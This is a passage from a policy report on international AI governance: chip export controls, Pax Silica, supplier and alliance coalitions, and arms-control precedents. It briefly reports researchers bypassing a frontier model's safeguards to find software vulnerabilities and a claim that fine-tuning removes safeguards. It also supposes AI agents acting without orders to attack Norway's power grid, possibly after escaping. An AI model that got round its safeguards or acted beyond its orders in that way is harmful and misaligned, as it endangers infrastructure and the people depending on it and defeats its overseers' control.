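| Design software | Synopsys, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML | Netherlands |
| Very pure materials and other critical machinery | Several companies | Japan |
| Making processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making memory | Samsung, SK Hynix | South Korea |
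| Refining rare earths | Chinese companies, with almost 90 per cent of the market | China |

With so few suppliers, r can be very low if their governments agree. But China's position in rare earths lets it retaliate in kind. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, shortly after the United States had extended its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The two governments then agreed to suspend these latest measures for a year.

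The United States began its current controls alone in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese chipmakers could still buy some of that equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to add their own controls. Japan's took effect in July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in September 2023 its new rules extended controls to the company's next most advanced machines.

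Both governments shared some of Washington's concerns about China, but they were also under pressure. Under its "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, much as under the old rules on resale. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that South Korean companies restricted memory sales and upgrades to their Chinese plants after similar pressure.

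The delay between the American and allied rules gave Chinese companies time to stock up. China accounted for 14 per cent of ASML's sales in 2022 and 36 per cent in 2024, mostly for older models that were still legal to sell there. Belfield argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because new ones soon make them obsolete. This is less true of chipmaking machines, which can run for decades.

### Selling to China under licence

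In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. By the measure used in American rules, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption that Washington would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Nvidia may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as it sells in the United States, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and the buyers must screen their own remote customers. The rule did not extend case-by-case review to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

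The Elcano Royal Institute uses the term "moving gap" for the American policy of letting China buy a generation of chips once the United States is moving to the next. Nvidia uses the income to pay for newer designs. The institute says the United States once aimed to stay four or five years ahead, and that the margin is now six to 18 months.

Permission has led to little trade so far. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips, and in August 2026 Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter assumed no data-centre revenue from China. The American decision to allow sales may still have weakened the coalition. ASML and the Japanese equipment makers are giving up sales at Washington's request, and it is harder for Washington to ask them to give up more when it earns a share of Nvidia's sales. CoCom had the same trouble when the United States objected to other countries' requests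 while submitting many of its own.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is the main American attempt to organise the countries in this supply chain. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* lists the seven governments that signed its non-binding first declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, and India signed in February 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine more parties at a summit in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature at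 that time. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) puts the total at 25 by August. A 35-country statement on AI opportunity is a separate document.

The Pax Silica declaration covers everything from minerals to data centres. Its signatories want to depend less on suppliers they don't trust, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology. They also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this promise came with no licensing requirement. It contrasts Pax Silica with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries and which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

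Members of the Pax Silica consortium have mostly worked on investment and trade. They have created a group of investors and planned "Pax Pass", a scheme to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should approach AI through opportunity and not mainly through restriction.

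The newest text, the San Francisco Declaration, comes closer to export control. Ten participants signed it on 15 November 2026, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints it in full. It defines "sensitive technologies" as those whose theft or transfer to hostile actors would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. It calls protecting them "a shared endeavor" and proposes five working groups, including one on security. A common definition is useful because CoCom's members often disagreed about what their lists covered. But the declaration names no products and forbids no sales, and neither the EU nor the Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed it.

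Pax Silica includes many of the suppliers that a coalition to withhold technology would need, but it isn't such a coalition yet. It mainly helps friendly countries build and buy technology, while individual countries withhold it through their own export laws. The US government may prefer this arrangement, because a formal coalition would give other members a say over American sales.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

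Belfield proposes to turn the export controls into a bargain. States in his Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country unless an international AI agency had found it compliant with the agency's safeguards. Countries that regulated frontier training and tracked their chips would be allowed to buy. He takes the idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspection.

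The restrictions would affect few buyers, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the chips in question make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. Only five producers would need to take part at first: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would have their own reason to keep the agreement, because a country offering cheap compute without rules could undercut their regulations and train dangerous systems.

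Belfield divides the plan into four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets an identity number, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Each seller documents who takes responsibility for a chip next, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Chips carry security features, such as a way to confirm their location.
4. Members stop selling to countries outside the agreement.

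One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded request and time the response. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that responds within five milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. Other features could stop owners from connecting chips into large clusters, or make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives outside approval. Buyers may well object to these features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking.

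Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that excluded states would see it as unfair. He expected the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent conditions on their access. The Emirates have since joined Pax Silica, which requires no safeguards from them on frontier training. Such conditions will be hard to introduce later for countries that already get the chips without them.

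For China, the plan has an advantage over ordinary export controls because it offers a way out of them. Belfield still thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, at least at first. An offer to China would also be less persuasive if the United States kept selling it better chips for a share of the revenue. Washington still has some leverage because it can withdraw the H200 licences, but it would be asking China to accept inspections in exchange for chips it had already sold without them.

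### A file instead of a machine

The Soviet buyers needed a ship to transport Toshiba's machines, and they needed engineers to install them in Leningrad. Kongsberg also signed a five-year service agreement. Each step gave someone a chance to notice or stop the sale. By comparison, the weights of R1, DeepSeek's model of January 2025, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. DeepSeek also published them, so people could get them without smuggling.

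Once a company in China or anywhere else publishes a model, a coalition of American allies prevents no damage by refusing to supply a similar one, because users can download the published model instead. For this reason, the AI Diffusion Rule exempted models that anyone could download, although it would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

Coalitions can withhold closed models more effectively than open ones, but the effect may not last long. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap varies by task and may have changed since. If it is close to three months, a state refused access to a closed model has to wait only a few months for a comparable open one.

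Restrictions may also make models harder to supervise. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that states and companies denied legitimate access turn to smugglers, foreign providers and models they run themselves, where nobody can monitor them. He also points out that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. His evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not how much dangerous activity there would be without them.

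Chips are physical goods, and even a freely available model needs them to run. A state that has a model's weights but few chips can't run many copies or easily train the next model. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of AI in a country even when controls on models fail, so leaks in the chip controls matter a good deal.

Smuggling is the best-known way around export controls, and may supply a third of China's compute. Gomes cites a 2025 American case involving a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of what smugglers brought into China through 2025.

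Renting chips is often legal because American export rules mainly cover the movement of chips, and using one from a distance doesn't usually count as an export. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented Nvidia machines and took the results home. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access. CoCom had a similar weakness over third countries, but rented chips don't have to travel on to the forbidden destination.

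China's own chip production has so far done less to weaken the export controls. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would amount to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 4 per cent in 2026 because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire supports the controls, and forecasts of Chinese chip production have been wrong before, but the estimate fits the other evidence that China still relies heavily on foreign chips.

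A coalition to withhold the weights of dangerous models would have to include China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers some hope, since the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to withhold nuclear technology from others while aiming missiles at each other. China and the United States might likewise agree that neither should publish a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. But many Chinese companies compete by releasing open models, whereas the Soviet Union had no such commercial reason to share bomb designs.

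### Whether denial buys time

The case for denial is that a slower rival gives everyone more time. If China has fewer chips, the United States can be more careful without losing its lead, and China has a reason to negotiate an end to the controls. The controls have slowed China to some extent. Its companies had to smuggle or rent chips they would otherwise have bought openly, and building a domestic substitute for ASML's best machines has taken years.

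Critics reply that the controls speed up China's replacement of foreign chips with its own. Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them a reason to buy Huawei's and help improve them. This is probably true, but China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022 to depend less on foreign suppliers, so lifting the controls would slow that effort but not end it.

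The other objection is that the controls may damage trust. Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold China back, and a government that believes this may expect any AI agreement to have the same purpose. The Cold War record is more encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union signed major arms control treaties in 1972 and 1987, while CoCom was in force, and the second came only months after the Toshiba scandal.

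But CoCom mostly withheld things other than the missiles those treaties limited. An AI agreement would probably limit compute, which the export controls also withhold. China could reasonably suspect that a cap on compute was another way to keep it behind, and the United States would have to decide whether to sell chips to a country whose compute it was trying to limit.

Withholding technology also delays rivals without determining how the leading countries use the extra time. If the United States uses a lead of six to 18 months to build more powerful systems as fast as it can, the controls will have made the race less even without making it safer. They would help more if the United States said what China could do to have them relaxed, such as letting inspectors count its largest computing clusters. China has the most reason to accept such an offer while it still needs foreign chips, so delaying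 the offer is likely to be a mistake.

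## Alliances and the reliability of their promises

Allies promise to help each other, which usually requires a greater sacrifice, at a worse time, than a supplier coalition's promise not to sell to outsiders. For AI, the help might be access to a leading developer's models or protection against a rival's models, and a country that relies on either has to judge whether its ally will provide it.

### What allies owe each other

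Political scientists define an alliance as a written agreement in which states promise to help each other in a military conflict, or at least to stay neutral, refrain from fighting each other or consult in a crisis. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, concentrates on defence pacts, whose members promise military help to any member that is attacked. A wartime coalition forms to defeat an enemy its members already face and usually breaks up afterwards. In a collective security system, every member promises to act against any member that attacks another, so the system is aimed at threats from inside the group.

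The League of Nations tried collective security in 1935, when Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member. The other members imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Italy conquered the country in seven months. The United Nations has stronger formal powers, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto their use. It therefore can't use them against the United States or China, the two leading AI countries, if the country targeted objects.

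NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and 30 other countries, rests on Article 5 of its 1949 treaty. Members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Because each member decides what help to give, a government that sent only medical supplies could claim to have complied. The US Senate wanted this latitude so that the treaty could not take the country to war without a vote in Congress.

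NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when members sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies and ships to patrol the Mediterranean. The promise to defend one another is more convincing than its wording alone would make it, because members have prepared to keep it. They have a joint command and shared war plans, and American troops are stationed in countries that an attacker would have to cross.

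### Why small allies pay less

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) why large allies tend to pay more than their share. Deterring an attack protects every member of an alliance, including those that paid nothing. Suppose a country values a total amount of defence G at v ln G, where v measures how much it has to protect, and each unit of defence costs 1. An extra unit is worth v/G to the country, so if it acts alone it stops buying at G = v.

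Suppose a large country with v = 9 allies with a small one with v = 3. The large country buys 9 units. Another unit would be worth only 3/9 to the small country, so it buys none. Together they would gain most from 12 units, but they end up with 9, and the large country pays for them all.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on 1964 figures for NATO's 14 members with armed forces. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, was the main exception at 7.7 per cent, and the correlation rises to 0.73 without it. The pattern weakened after the late 1960s, when NATO relied more on conventional forces, which mainly protect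 the places where they are stationed.

AI safety research is also a public good, since one country's discovery of a dangerous flaw helps everyone who uses the model. The British government's AI testing institute has about six times the budget of its American counterpart, although the theory might lead one to expect the United States to pay for most of this research and Britain to contribute little. The difference can still fit the theory, because v stands for how much a government values the result, which need not follow the size of its economy. American companies also do a lot of testing. Either way, allies can't assume that the largest member will supply enough safety research because it has the most at stake.

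### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes the two main fears inside an alliance. A state may fear abandonment, in which its ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which the ally drags it into a war over something it doesn't care about. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A government can reassure a nervous ally with a firmer promise, but the ally may then take greater risks.

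Taiwan shows how an ally can give its protector more reason to defend it. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954 and kept the wording vague about how it would respond to an attack, so that China would fear American intervention but Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, couldn't count on it. By August 1958, Chiang had moved a third of his forces to small islands just off the Chinese coast. Storm explains that losing the islands could then have endangered his whole government, which gave the United States much more reason to defend them than their own value did.

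Governments can manage both risks through the treaty. *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's dissertation on alliance negotiations, studies how they do this by varying the precision of their promises and the strength of their joint institutions.

Both fears apply to AI. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on American models has to worry that Washington will cut it off. It could also be drawn into a conflict it had no part in starting, for example if it hosts data centres that train models for the American military and China attacks them.

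### Deterring an attack on someone else

Threatening to fight for an ally is called extended deterrence. It is less believable than a threat to defend oneself, and during the Cold War it meant that an American president might have to risk New York to save Hamburg. But the threat may not have to be very believable. Suppose an attacker gains g if the protector stays out and loses l if the protector fights, and thinks the chance of a fight is p. Attacking doesn't pay if

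p > g/(g + l).

If an attacker would lose 19 times as much in a nuclear war as it could gain by attacking, a 5 per cent chance of American intervention is about enough to deter it.

Reassuring allies takes a much more credible promise than deterring an enemy does. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that the Europeans needed ninety-five. A promise of access to AI has to meet the higher standard. A hospital that uses a foreign model every day needs to be confident that the model will be available tomorrow, and a rival's uncertainty about that doesn't help it.

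### How often allies have kept their word

Early statistical studies suggested that allies joined each other's wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of those allies had never promised to do so. They read what each treaty required and in which circumstances, and found that states kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, used a similar method but continued the count to 2003. Storm reports that they found states kept their promises much less often.

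| Promises counted | Period | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues, all types of promise studied | 1816 to 1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all types | 1816 to 2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816 to 2003 | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, cases after 1945 | 1945 to 2003 | 14% |

The 14 per cent comes from only 43 cases, and the Arab League accounts for seven of the broken promises. Staying neutral is easier than going to war, so alliances will look more reliable in a sample with more neutrality pacts.

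The main problem with measuring the reliability of alliances by counting wars is that aggressors prefer victims whose allies look unlikely to help. Suppose that of 100 alliances, 80 are firm and would be honoured 90 per cent of the time, and 20 are weak and would be honoured 20 per cent of the time. The average is 76 per cent. If aggressors attack only 5 per cent of the firm alliances and half of the weak ones, there are 14 wars, and allies help in about 5.6 of them. A researcher who counts wars would then estimate reliability at 40 per cent.

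These numbers are invented, but Storm finds signs of the same problem in the data, which include only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths. Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active after 1945 faced such a war, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. NATO does not appear because the definition excludes the attacks of September 2001.

An ally also counts as helping only if it joins the war, which in practice means contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count the United States as breaking its promise in all five cases where it owed help. Two of these come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, when the United States had treaties to defend both sides. Another is the 1958 crisis over Taiwan's islands, even though the United States gave Taiwan's air force missiles that helped it win its air battles, escorted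 supply ships, and landed guns capable of firing nuclear shells. China then declared a ceasefire, and Taiwan kept the islands.

So the 14 per cent figure greatly understates how reliable a typical alliance is. The 74.5 per cent figure is more believable for its period, though it has the same selection problem. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds again found that states kept about three-quarters of their promises, and that major powers broke theirs more often than smaller states. The major powers' worse record is a bad sign for countries that depend on AI from the United States or China.

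### Britain and the American bomb

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for allies sharing a decisive technology. In 1941, British scientists were ahead in showing that a uranium bomb was feasible, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. The British were slow to respond. By the end of 1942, the Americans had overtaken them and, seeing little more to gain, began to restrict the information they shared.

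Winston Churchill restored the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. He and Roosevelt agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial use it could make of atomic energy after the war. British scientists went to work at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a note promising that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat.

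Roosevelt had made these promises in secret. Most members of Congress knew nothing of them when they passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which banned giving information about atomic weapons to any foreign country. The act treated Britain the same as the Soviet Union. Roosevelt had died by then, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 note. The note referred to the bomb project by its British code name, "Tube Alloys", and someone had apparently filed it with naval papers because the name sounded related to ships.

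In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own atomic bomb. A year later it gave up its veto over American use of atomic weapons in exchange for limited technical information. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. By then the first Soviet satellite had alarmed Washington, and in July 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the next day the two governments signed an agreement that is still in force.

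Britain regained American nuclear help after showing that it could build a bomb alone. If allies had to prove the same ability in AI before getting help, each would have a reason to train its own frontier models, and an agreement to slow down would be harder to reach with more developers. Most allies would also struggle to train such models. Britain took almost six years from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, even with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and Europe today has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. But countries can now download open models while they build up their own industries, and Britain had no equivalent.

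### American bombs on allied bases

Other NATO members got a more limited arrangement, called nuclear sharing. Outside experts estimate that the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard them, and electronic locks make them unusable without codes from Washington. In a war, allied pilots could drop them, but only after the American president had authorized their use.

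The host governments also have some control, since they can refuse to let their pilots fly. NATO members other than France discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966. The United States had already promised in 1962 to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons, "time and circumstances permitting". One purpose of these arrangements was to give West Germany enough of a role that it would not want its own bomb.

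Access to a closed AI model through the cloud resembles the American half of this arrangement, because the developer keeps the weights, the ally uses the model, and Washington can cut the connection. It lacks the allies' half, since the model can run without their consent and they have no planning group where they could object before losing access.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

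Three days later, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the letter came from the Commerce Department. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

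Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The letter didn't explain the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it tested other models and found that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. If so, the order withheld something that foreigners could already get from China. But Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, and it was already in a dispute with the government. Martin reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous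 weapons, and that the Pentagon had responded by blacklisting it as a supplier.

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme were still waiting for approval when the controls ended. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

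Like the McMahon Act, the order did not distinguish between allies and rivals. Britain, Japan and other allies got no exemption, even though they had signed the Pax Silica declaration, which promised access for trusted partners. Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Many allied politicians concluded that their countries needed their own models. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collects reactions from France, Britain and the Netherlands. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, who had just resigned as a British defence minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Most of the people quoted were out of office and risked nothing by demanding independence, but some ministers agreed with them. France's Europe minister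 called for more investment. Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire* quotes Britain's AI minister, who described reliance on foreign AI as a threat to national security, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who wanted middle powers to train frontier models together.

The order also hurt American interests. Brookings pointed out that the Trump administration had been promoting exports of America's "full AI technology stack", and that the cut-off confirmed many foreign governments' existing fears about relying on it. DW reported an open letter in which more than 170 technology executives warned that the order took strong tools away from people defending computer networks. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) notes that 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using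 an earlier Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities.

The ban lasted nineteen days, far less than the twelve years Britain waited for Congress to change the law and end the McMahon Act's ban on sharing. But this ban began with just an official letter, and another letter could start a new one as quickly. A duty to consult might have helped, since British testers could have told Washington whether the flaw was serious. However, if the duty applied only when time and circumstances permitted, the government could still have claimed that it had no time to ask.

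### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an alliance of democracies for AI that same month, in an essay called *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). His argument has five steps:

1. AI may soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and would then be the main source of military and economic power.
2. A country that fell even three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen against modern marines.
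3. AI could make dictatorship more repressive and perhaps permanent.
4. So the most powerful countries should be democracies, or there should at least be strong protections against AI-driven repression.
5. Democracies can secure their lead by sharing chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and denying them to adversaries.

Coalition members would also coordinate safety rules, share economic benefits and defend each other "with AI and from adversaries' AI". They would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

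The second step is doubtful on present evidence. The American lead over China now looks more like six to 18 months than three years, though Amodei might answer that each month will matter more as AI speeds up its own development. The fifth step has the same weaknesses as any supplier coalition. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

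Amodei treats democracies as natural partners, and they do seem to break fewer alliance promises. But the political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that this is only because democracies tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody tests their promises. The June order came from a democracy, and Amodei's plan wouldn't have prevented it. Members would share chips, but the plan includes no explicit promise of access to models, and each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

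In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects that the risks Amodei fears would cross a coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whichever side their governments were on. Ryan thinks that a closed group would struggle to check what happens outside it, and that countries with no part in writing the rules would have little reason to obey them. He points out that the IAEA was designed for rivals as well as friends. He would start with a United Nations process on verification and give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards.

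Part of this objection is weaker than it looks. Ryan wants inspectors to see where the risks are, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A coalition that made American developers submit to outside tests would cover a large share of the danger even if China did not sign. Ryan also acknowledges that universal agreements can be hard. In 2001, for example, the United States abandoned a decade of negotiations on how to verify the ban on biological weapons.

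But the objection is strong where Amodei's two aims conflict. He wants the coalition both to outcompete its adversaries and to reduce the risks of AI. If China believes the coalition exists to defeat it, China will speed up its AI development, and coalition members will then be reluctant to slow down for safety. The Decoder called the plan Cold War logic, but the Cold War alliances eventually needed arms control agreements with the other side.

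### Rivals against a common threat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, proposes an international halt on AI development, starting with the United States and China. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this halt with coalitions that rivals formed against a greater danger. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia in 481 BC, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

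MIRI contrasts these coalitions with NATO, which tries to deter an enemy. It expects that some governments and companies will want superintelligence too badly for deterrence to work, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible. That would be expensive, but the United States spent more than 40 per cent of its annual output on the Second World War at the war's peak. The halt would be temporary, and countries would use the time to make AI safe, much as the Allies planned the post-war financial system while still fighting.

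The examples show that hostile governments can cooperate, but they may not do so in time. Britain and France tried to reach an alliance with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939 and failed. Stalin instead accepted Germany's offer of half of Poland. The three-power alliance against Hitler came together only in 1941, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. If governments need an attack to convince them that AI is a common enemy, and MIRI is right about what superintelligence would do, the coalition would form too late.

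Stalin's bargain also has a parallel in AI, since whoever first builds the supposed enemy stands to gain enormous wealth and power. MIRI admits that the threat is not clear at present and, unlike a hostile state, is not external, but hopes the danger will become obvious in time. A serious but non-catastrophic accident might make it obvious, but could also convince each government that it must control the technology before the other does. The American proposal for a channel to report AI incidents to China is a much smaller step, though it might help the two governments notice the same danger.

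### When the attack comes from an ally's AI

Most alliance treaties depend on the term "armed attack". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice took this to mean, roughly, an armed incursion traceable to a particular state. NATO broadened the meaning in 2001 when it applied Article 5 to an attack by a terrorist group, once it was satisfied that the attack had come from abroad. Since 2014 its leaders have also accepted that a cyberattack could qualify, which they would decide case by case.

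Suppose an American developer's AI agents, acting without orders, break into Norway's electricity grid and black out Oslo in January, and people die. Because the attack came from abroad and did as much harm as a bombing, Norway could make a decent case for invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty. But the treaty would then oblige the United States to help defend Norway against an American company's software. Military force would be useless. Norway would need someone to shut down the agents and hand over the records of what they did, and it would want compensation.

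Alliances have a poor record when one member harms another. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary, its Warsaw Pact ally, in 1956, and no other member defended Hungary. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, NATO had no way to settle the quarrel between Turkey and Greece, and Greece left the alliance's military command for six years. Amodei's mutual defence promise covers only adversaries' AI. His coalition would deal with its own members' systems through safety testing, which may prevent accidents but gives no rights to a member harmed by one.

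Treaties on accidents provide a better model. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states agreed to notify each other quickly of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across a border. A 1972 convention makes a country liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it wasn't negligent. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. Neither treaty requires proof that anyone intended an attack.

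An AI clause would also need a duty to stop the system. In the first hours, nobody may know whether the agents escaped, were stolen or were sent by a government. In 2001, NATO took three weeks to confirm that the September 11 attacks had come from abroad. Allies could agree that the country hosting a suspect system must suspend it when another member asks, and that they will determine responsibility later. They would have to expect false alarms and perhaps requests meant to hurt a competitor. The United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, would also be giving smaller allies a power over American models that it has so far used only on its own authority.

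## Limits agreed between rivals, and how they are checked

Allies broadly want the same outcome, so they can leave many of their promises unchecked. Rivals who agree to limit a weapon each have reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating, so much of their negotiation is about how to check compliance. They can also make smaller agreements that limit nothing, such as a promise to warn each other of accidents. The United States and China made an agreement of this kind about AI in September 2026.

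### Crisis lines and rules of behaviour

Confidence-building measures make rivals' actions easier to interpret, or help them talk in a crisis, without reducing either side's capabilities. The best-known example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts that the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add permanent centres for exchanging notices, and since 2013 these have also handled cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

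At sea, the danger came from the American and Soviet navies harassing each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The navies met every year to review complaints. Neither had to give up any ships, and they needed no inspectors because the crew affected by a breach could see it themselves.

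Some definitions describe confidence-building measures as voluntary, but the 1972 agreement was legally binding. Unlike arms control, it regulated how ships behaved and left both fleets free to grow. An arms limit restricts what a state may own or build, and a state can break it in secret.

Crisis lines also work only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The same year, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised other states under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

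### Why rivals accept limits, and why they rarely do

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants and in spending less on preparing for one. In 1921, Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy and could not outbuild the United States. A limit let Japan stop a race it would have lost and the United States stay ahead at lower cost.

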